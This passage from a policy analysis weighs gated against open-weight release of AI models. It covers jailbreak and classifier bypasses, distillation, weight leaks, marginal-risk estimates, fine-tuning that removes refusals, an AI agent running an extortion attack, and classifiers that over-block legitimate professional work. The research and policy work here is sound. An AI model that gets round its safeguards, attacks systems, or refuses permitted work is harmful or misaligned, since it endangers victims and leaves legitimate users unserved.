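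### Blocking requests, repairing faults and withdrawing the model

Classifiers work even when the host doesn't know who is asking. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid contest without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible.

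Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower bypass, which led to the June shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass in over 99% of cases, and applied it to all users when the model returned. The new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

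Classifiers have a deeper limit in biology. Two researchers in the September report used Claude to design or modify toxins, in projects with largely medical aims. The classifier let most of this through, as Anthropic had intended, because the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison and the request doesn't show which. Anthropic concludes that only trusted-user programs can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities. The reasoning is sound, although Anthropic runs such programs and so has an interest in the conclusion. If a host can't tell good uses from bad ones by the request, it needs to know something about the person making it.

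A user whose request is wrongly blocked or sent to a weaker model also needs to be told. A chemist who doesn't know that an answer came from a weaker model may rely on it. Two days after the launch, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company would disclose when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds.

Gated access can be withdrawn, unlike published weights. The June shutdown showed that withdrawal works, though it cut off every user at once. But it ends only future use, so users keep the attack code they have written, the flaws they have found and the answers they have saved.

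### How abilities escape a gate

Fine-tuning a hosted model can weaken its refusals, just as fine-tuning open weights can. The host can inspect the training examples and still has its classifiers, which the customer's training doesn't change. But a customer might train the model to disguise harmful answers so that the classifiers miss them. Tests of the original model are therefore poor evidence of how a fine-tuned version will behave, and a license for hosted access should not automatically include fine-tuning.

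Distillation is a larger leak. Anthropic attributes campaigns to distill Claude to seven Chinese companies, and gives totals for all of them except SenseTime and MiniMax:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
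| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic has campaigned for action against distillation, so it has reason to stress the threat, but by reporting these numbers it also admits that its ordinary access controls let an enormous amount of traffic through.

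Stricter access controls gave better protection. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A regulator that licenses one model with strict access controls may therefore achieve little if a comparable model has loose ones.

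A distilled copy of a gated model may end up public, because Z.ai and several of the other companies publish weights. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject, and the original's safeguards don't carry over. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation.

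Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief would get the whole model. For Fable, it would also remove the classifiers, which are the most important protection. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so a regulator would need to ask where every copy is and who can access it. If a closed model is poorly secured, its weights could be stolen and published.

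The 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model is the main example of a gated download failing. Meta reviewed researchers' applications case by case, but someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta kept granting applications and had some copies taken down, but it could not recover the rest.

One leak cannot establish how often gated downloads fail, and Meta's checks were light compared with what a regulator might demand. But the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients, even if each one is unlikely to leak the weights. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. If better vetting cut each recipient's chance to 0.1%, the chance with 200 recipients would still be about 18%, which is high for a model that could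 help cause mass deaths. The risk of stolen logins for a hosted model grows in the same way, but the host can close a stolen account. A regulator should approve a gated download of a dangerous model only if the group of recipients is very small or the regulator could accept the weights becoming public.

### Who is kept out, and who decides

Strict vetting excludes some people who would use a model well. Anthropic at first limited academic biologists and chemists to its Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions in their fields. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate program. In security, individuals cannot get access above the Defense tier. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work, so a skilled newcomer may not qualify.

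Foreign users face further obstacles. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran. After the June shutdown, access to Mythos 5 at first returned only for US organizations. The US government also helps review every application for the Specialized tier, so a European power company may need US cooperation to test its own grid with the least restricted version. Some foreign bodies do have access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos Preview.

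Under an earlier version of the verification program's rules, Anthropic could refuse applicants because of their line of work, because it could not confirm their identity, or because a government could force them to hand over access. It was more cautious with organizations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them requires a private company to judge foreign legal systems and decide which countries' defenders to trust.

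Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI runs a similar system, with stronger vetting and monitoring for more permissive models. Both companies can therefore influence which security firms succeed. Anthropic also competes with some of these firms. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that in August it put Mythos 5 into its own product, Claude Security, while partners' tools were still "coming soon". Other firms still cannot apply to sell a product that lets customers give Mythos their own instructions.

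A licensing authority could reduce this conflict by setting the grounds for refusal and letting the host apply them. Rejected applicants can already reapply to Anthropic after seven days. They should also get written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company, particularly when the company sells a competing product.

### What an application should state

"Gated" can describe a list of 50 companies or a web form that asks for an email address. An application for a license should therefore state:

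- how many people and organizations may enter at each tier, and how far those numbers can grow before the developer must apply again;
- what applicants must prove, which proofs the developer checks, and which it takes on trust;
- which safeguards each tier removes, and whether users may fine-tune the model or build products on it for others;
- what records the developer keeps, for how long, and which customers are exempt;
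- what share of planted misuse the monitoring team caught, and how long it took;
- how quickly the developer can close an account, repair a fault for everyone, or cut off one group of users without shutting out the rest;
- how many answers one customer can collect, and how the developer detects many accounts acting together;
- where copies of the weights are, who can reach them, and how they held up when outsiders tried to steal them;
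- who has applied and been refused, on what grounds, and who hears appeals;
- for a gated download, who will receive the weights, and what the developer expects to happen if one recipient publishes them.

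## How much danger a release adds to what is already available

A host's checks protect less if attackers can download a comparable model from someone else. Before letting a developer publish a model's weights, a regulator needs to know what people can already do without them, and how soon they could do more even if the weights stayed private. The NTIA based its 2024 recommendation on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already available. Since then, government testers have measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, and OpenAI has tested how dangerous it could make one of its own models before publishing it.

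### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the method that later work builds on. Some of the 25 authors worked at Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, which benefit from open models, but the steps themselves don't favor either side. For each kind of misuse, an assessor should:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
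2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Give evidence of what open weights add, taking the existing risk and defenses into account.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. In one, fake sexual images of real people, they found that open image models added considerable marginal risk. People had already used Photoshop to make such images for years, and one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But open models let people with little skill make images of a specific person, sometimes on a phone, and had already harmed real victims. Defenses were weak because the images can spread through anonymous or encrypted channels.

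For programs that search software for flaws, they judged the added danger to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, defenders could run the same tools first, and there was no known evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. In the sixth step, they wrote that this judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would leave the balance between attack and defense roughly unchanged. The hacking models of 2026 put both assumptions in doubt.

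Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. One was the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, whose discussion of cyberattacks gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. It also isn't evidence that a release is safe, although people who favor open release sometimes treat it that way.

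The framework spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, summarized its steps within three months, and the NTIA's three comparisons follow the same reasoning. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a model. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. They report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

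Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the framework to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. It includes no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release, or for counting what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### How far open models trail at hacking

The best public measurements of what is already available concern hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the capability lag, which is how long after a closed model reaches a level of ability an open-weight model does too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

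The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 usually require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

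The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier, and stalled around step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

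From these results, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks to test on. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies would be harder to attack. But AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

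Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, which the testers ran with their hosts' safeguards switched off. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

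Those averages make K3 look safer than it is, because it finished the entire network attack in one of its ten runs. An attacker who can make ten attempts cares more about the best run than the average one. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from outside government. K3 continued long attacks after setbacks much more reliably than earlier open models did, but it had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

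Two stronger open models followed within months. One was GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai held back for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that the model can build complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent results are more useful. Barry, who works at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview came out (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack.

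Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither finished the hardest one.

| Open model | Test | Closed level it matched | Lag |
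|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, to publication of the weights |

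The lag in general ability seems a little shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. By May 2026, its estimate was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A regulator that used the general figure would expect hacking skills to reach the public sooner than Epoch's hacking index suggests. Lags in other dangerous fields could differ from the general figure just as much.

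### What a lag in months leaves out

Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. Between July and December, AISI's estimate of the lag hardly changed, but downloadable models became much more capable, because closed models had made some of their largest gains in hacking that spring. This is a weakness in the scheme by Tse and colleagues, which bases scrutiny on distance from the closed frontier, since a model well below the frontier of late 2026 may still be better at hacking than any model of 2025.

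An experiment on the Firefox browser gives a better idea of the absolute danger. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these fixes, and the model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

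A release can add danger by making attacks cheaper, which lag doesn't measure. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. (AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.) For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra runs would not help much on the hardest steps, because V4-Pro was not good enough at them. But on narrow tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack with the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

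Being able to retry easily helps attackers more when their failures go unnoticed, as when they search published code for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts inside a hospital's network would expose an intruder trying to stay hidden.

For people without expensive hardware, the lag is longer. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year. A regulator worried about lone attackers might use that figure, although many such attackers could rent a server instead.

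### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most of these tests used open models as released, but a skilled attacker would first train the model further. OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss is the most detailed published attempt to measure what such an attacker could gain and compare it with what was already available.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played a hypothetical attacker who had technical skill, specialized data and at least $1 million of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training tools and relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

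They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contests in which players break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

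They then compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

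The hacking training achieved very little. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model finished any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. The trained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

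OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed these results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model with "High" capability can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The test was good evidence for the decision OpenAI faced. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. They also admit that a better attacker might have more data and better tools, or might restore material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

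The choice of baselines is more open to question. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 shows whether the two are equally capable, but publishing the weights of a model no better than o3 would still add access that nobody controls. The set of open models available for comparison was also changing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. If OpenAI had published gpt-oss a few months earlier, the same model would have had fewer open rivals and a larger marginal risk.

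The hacking result also went out of date within a year. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack once in ten runs without extra training. The simulated networks were different from those in the 2025 test, but a regulator could hardly have relied on the earlier finding for long.

### From months to harm

A lag or a test score doesn't say how much harm a release would do. One simple way to estimate it is to ask how much sooner the release gives people uncontrolled access to an ability:

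added harm = monthly expected harm × months brought forward

The monthly figure should include only harm beyond what a hosted version would cause. If, to use invented numbers, criminals would do $5 million of damage a month with a hosted model and $25 million with a downloadable one, the figure would be $20 million. The result also depends on what would happen if the developer did not publish the weights.

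| If this developer holds back (invented figures) | Months brought forward | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes a comparable model one month later | 1 | $20 million |
| A rival publishes one five months later | 5 | $100 million |
| Regulators keep every comparable model private for two years | 24 | $480 million |

The months in this formula run from one open release to the next comparable one, whereas the lag that AISI and Epoch measure runs from a closed model to the first comparable open one. In 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in late July, Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in November. Each was better at hacking than the one before. If any one of the first three models had been withheld, the public would have had something at least as good within about one to three months.

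Each company could therefore say truthfully that its release added little. Together, though, the four releases brought strong hacking ability to the public much sooner than if all of them had stayed private. A developer can reasonably base its decision on what its rivals will do, but a regulator with authority over those rivals should not accept the same excuse from each of them. An American regulator can give the excuse some weight, because it can refuse an American release but not the next one from Beijing.

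Releasing a model only a few months before others do can still matter when the possible harm is extreme. Suppose publishing a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of an attack that kills 50,000 people. That is 50 expected deaths a month, or 250 if the release comes five months before anyone else's. Nobody can estimate such a probability well, so the estimate of deaths is also unreliable.

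The formula also leaves out several factors. Harm is unlikely to be the same every month, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and defenders need time to respond. Other developers can build on published weights, so one release may speed up the next. A release may also help defenders, which would lower the monthly harm figure, possibly below zero.

### When small increases add up

Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. Ten developers apply one after another, and each model raises the current risk by exactly 5%. All ten pass, and the risk is then 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times the original. After fifteen such releases it would have more than doubled, even though each release met the 5% limit.

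The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Tse and colleagues cite on this point, warns of this kind of compounding. Wallace and colleagues also warn of it and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. If the regulator measured every model against the risk on one chosen date and allowed a total increase of 20%, it would approve the first three models and refuse the fourth, which would bring the increase to about 22%. The fourth developer might rightly complain that its model is no worse than the three already approved, but any limit on a total, such as a fishing quota, has this effect on latecomers.

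### Which baseline a regulator should fix

A fixed baseline also has a drawback: once a dangerous model is public, refusing an equally capable one prevents little harm and denies people its benefits. The abandoned American export rule went to the other extreme and gave full credit for whatever was already public, while California's law and the FRONTIER Act give no credit for other AI models.

A middle course seems better. The regulator could first compare the published model with the same model run on the developer's servers. This is the fairest measure of the risk that openness itself adds, and Kapoor and colleagues accept the comparison, provided the assessor tests how well the developer's safeguards work. The regulator could then measure how far the total risk from all open models has risen since a fixed date, and refuse a release that would take the increase past a set limit.

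The regulator could make an exception for a model that only duplicates one already public. The public model should be as capable as the new one in the field at issue, after similar retraining, and no harder or more expensive to run. A version of GLM-5.3 that worked on an ordinary laptop would not be a duplicate, because many more people could use it. A developer should not be able to cite its own earlier release, because it could then raise the limit for itself one step at a time. The regulator should move the fixed date forward only when it has evidence that defenses have improved, not because people have become used to the risk.

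This would be easiest to apply to hacking, where the regulator could start from AISI's measurements. AISI states that its lag estimate does not cover other abilities. For biology, the regulator could use the method from the gpt-oss test, but that test's baselines date from the summer of 2025, so it would have to commission new tests of both open and closed models before setting a limit.

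## Whether open weights help defenders and outside researchers

Estimates of marginal risk mostly cover what a release gives attackers. The same release gives researchers a model whose internals they can study, and security teams one they can run without a host's permission. Users get a copy that keeps working if a host withdraws its own models. If these benefits are large enough, publishing a model could make people safer overall. The research benefit is real, though vetted access could provide much of it. Open models have helped defenders in at least one emergency, but attackers can use them too and often move faster. So far, people have mostly argued for the value of a copy that nobody can withdraw, rather than demonstrated it.

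### Research that needed the weights

Some experiments require researchers to read or change what happens inside a model, which an ordinary API does not allow. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared how 13 open-weight chat models process harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found one pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The finding helps explain why refusal training is so easy to undo, but attackers can also use it to remove refusals with little computing power.

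Researchers also needed open weights to compute the character strings that made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests. The companies behind those closed models learned of a flaw in their products from this work. To measure the safety gap, Dombrowski and colleagues also needed models whose safeguards they could remove.

Researchers could have done much of this work through vetted access if developers had let them read and edit the model's internal activity. But a study of 13 models from several companies would have needed every company's agreement, and a company might refuse a study likely to embarrass it. Other teams would need the same access to check the results. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) lists stability and reproducibility among the benefits of open models for researchers. A downloaded copy stays the same even if a host changes or retires its version during an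 experiment.

Published weights are not always enough for outside researchers. O'Brien and colleagues had to train models from scratch to learn whether filtering training data works, so they needed data and computing power more than someone else's finished model.

Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes open models, finds little empirical evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. He would give special legal protection only to genuine noncommercial research. The evidence may be scarce partly because it is hard to count the discoveries researchers would have missed without the weights.

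Researchers made most of these discoveries on models much weaker than those a license would cover, so a regulator could leave the weaker models open and require developers of the most dangerous ones to give vetted researchers deep access. However, results from small models may not hold for large ones, as the disagreement over filtering shows. Vetted access would therefore be a fair substitute for open weights only if the researchers could publish without the developer's approval.

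### How security teams use open models

The best-documented defensive use followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the intrusion through language models it already used to sort security alerts. Its investigators then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hosted models refused the work, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

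Vetted hosted access could have prevented the refusals only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Even a two-day wait for approval is long during a break-in. Vetting also wouldn't have provided the second advantage Hugging Face reports, which was that the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

Supporters of open weights sometimes overstate what this case shows. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), an essay by Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection, credits GLM-5.2 with helping deter the attack, but investigators used the model to analyze the attack afterward. Hugging Face itself, which has a commercial interest in open models, wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

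Tests by security companies are also encouraging. Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating attacks and finding software flaws, at half the cost. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), it was the first open-weight model that Graphistry would recommend to people who want near-best security work. XBOW, which sells automated break-in tests, thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag. For many defenders, a cheap, private, slightly older model may be more useful than the best one.

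Open weights can also be combined with vetting. In late July, Cisco released Antares, a family of small open-weight models, to verified defenders through Hugging Face. The models search software for flaws. Leaking them would probably do less harm than leaking a large general-purpose model, which makes a gated download easier to justify.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

When defenders and attackers get the same model on the same day, defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code and systems freely, and fixing a flaw shuts out every attacker who relied on it. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so the balance depends heavily on how fast people fix them.

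Current figures suggest attackers have the advantage. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which turned up 1,587 confirmed serious flaws. By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 of them, and maintainers had fixed 75, Aspen Digital reports. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. According to a tracker Aspen Digital cites, attackers begin using a flaw less than a day after it becomes public, on average. The median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. These two figures cover different sets of flaws, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how long systems stay exposed.

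Suppose attackers and defenders both find the same flaw on the day a model comes out, and the attackers are ready a day later. If the median repair time is 43 days, half of the defenders are still exposed after six weeks. A two-month head start would let most of them fix the flaw before the attacks began. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was only about a third of the median repair time.

The balance could shift toward defenders once developers routinely scan software before they release it, because attackers would have fewer flaws to find. But publishing a fix can help attackers. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

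Some victims would gain little from a better model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig believes an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have brought the records back. The agent relied partly on a weakness known since 2021 and a default signing key public since 2020, both of which the victim could have fixed without AI.

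### Keeping a model when a host withdraws it

The June 2026 shutdown is the main test of the claim that open weights make users more resilient. Users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 18 days, whether or not they had done anything wrong. They could not have kept local copies of those models, because Anthropic had never published the weights. The realistic fallback was an open model some months behind, which could have handled routine work but might have failed at the hardest tasks.

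Customers could also have switched to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover, or to another company's. A local copy is most useful when every suitable host is unavailable or, as at Hugging Face, refuses the work. Aspen Digital argues that organizations now need plans for losing access to leading models, whether a government or a vendor cuts them off.

A local copy is useful in an emergency only if someone has prepared it. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a capable model before an incident. Defenders also need hardware to run the model and staff to maintain it, which could cost a small business more than a short outage would. The machine running the model can become a target. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers have made an AI agent to hijack models left open to the internet,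 and that they use the hijacked models to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

Organizations without their own hardware can still benefit from open weights, because several competing companies can host the same model. Kostanyan's essay cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through APIs. That is good evidence of dependence, but not of how much users have lost because of it. Users of open weights still depend on whoever trains the next version. In early July, six of the seven best open models were Chinese, according to Aspen Digital. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, existing copies would keep working, but users would have to look elsewhere for improvements.

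### Documented misuse of open-weight models

The clearest harm from downloaded weights is still the fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. Evidence about hacking is much weaker because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used or whether the attacker downloaded it.

In a 2026 case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained unusually good evidence by recovering a Chinese-speaking hacker's logs. The hacker used DeepSeek to choose targets, find published attack code and try to break in without human help. The hacker went after more than 460 targets. Both of DeepSeek's unaided attempts in the logs failed because the targets' settings blocked them. The hacker did better with conventional methods, stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 servers.

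DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this hacker used the company's own API, where DeepSeek could have monitored the requests or closed the account. The case is therefore evidence against weak controls at a host, not against downloadable weights. OpenAI, by contrast, told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused improper requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

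The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they adopted AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated news report from August 2026. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers used DeepSeek throughout some operations. One group used it to write attack code, and another to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third group used a model that the researchers could identify only as probably DeepSeek. The researchers thought hackers chose DeepSeek for its weak safeguards and low cost. They had seen no attack with the stronger Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

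This is fairly good evidence that hackers use DeepSeek's models, but weaker evidence about the effect of publishing the weights. The groups may have used the models through an API, as the hacker in the Unit 42 case did, and attacks may have doubled partly for other reasons. TeamT5 also found a group using Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

Attribution was even weaker for an attack on Taiwan's government in July. The attackers cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to open-source models, but the only products it names are Hermes and OpenClaw, which are agent frameworks (programs that let a model use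 tools and carry out long tasks). The DeepSeek hacker ran Hermes with a hosted model, so the use of an open-source framework does not prove that the weights were downloaded. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by describing the work as authorized testing, which suggests they had not removed those safeguards.

Sysdig could not identify the model used in its extortion case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale. Google was highly confident that they had used an AI model, because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't think the model was its own Gemini, but could not identify which model it was.

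Criminals' claims are unreliable too. Xanthorox's sellers advertised the service as an independent model, but Google found that it ran on commercial APIs with their safeguards bypassed. Axios reports that hackers on Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get around GLM-5.2's safeguards, which suggests interest but isn't evidence of attacks.

None of these hacking cases establishes that an attacker downloaded a model's weights and used them to do serious damage.

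### Why the record is so incomplete

Investigators learned about several of these attacks because the attackers were careless. In the DeepSeek case, the hacker's agent accidentally put the contents of his home directory online. Researchers studying the Taiwan attack found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. A careful attacker who runs a model privately may leave nothing that identifies the model.

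A company that hosts a model can see far more of its misuse than one that releases the weights. Anthropic could describe how a Russian espionage group's agents rebuilt their malware each time a security product detected it, because the group was using Claude. Counting known cases would therefore make hosted models look more dangerous, relative to open ones, than they are. Counts must also account for how many people use each model.

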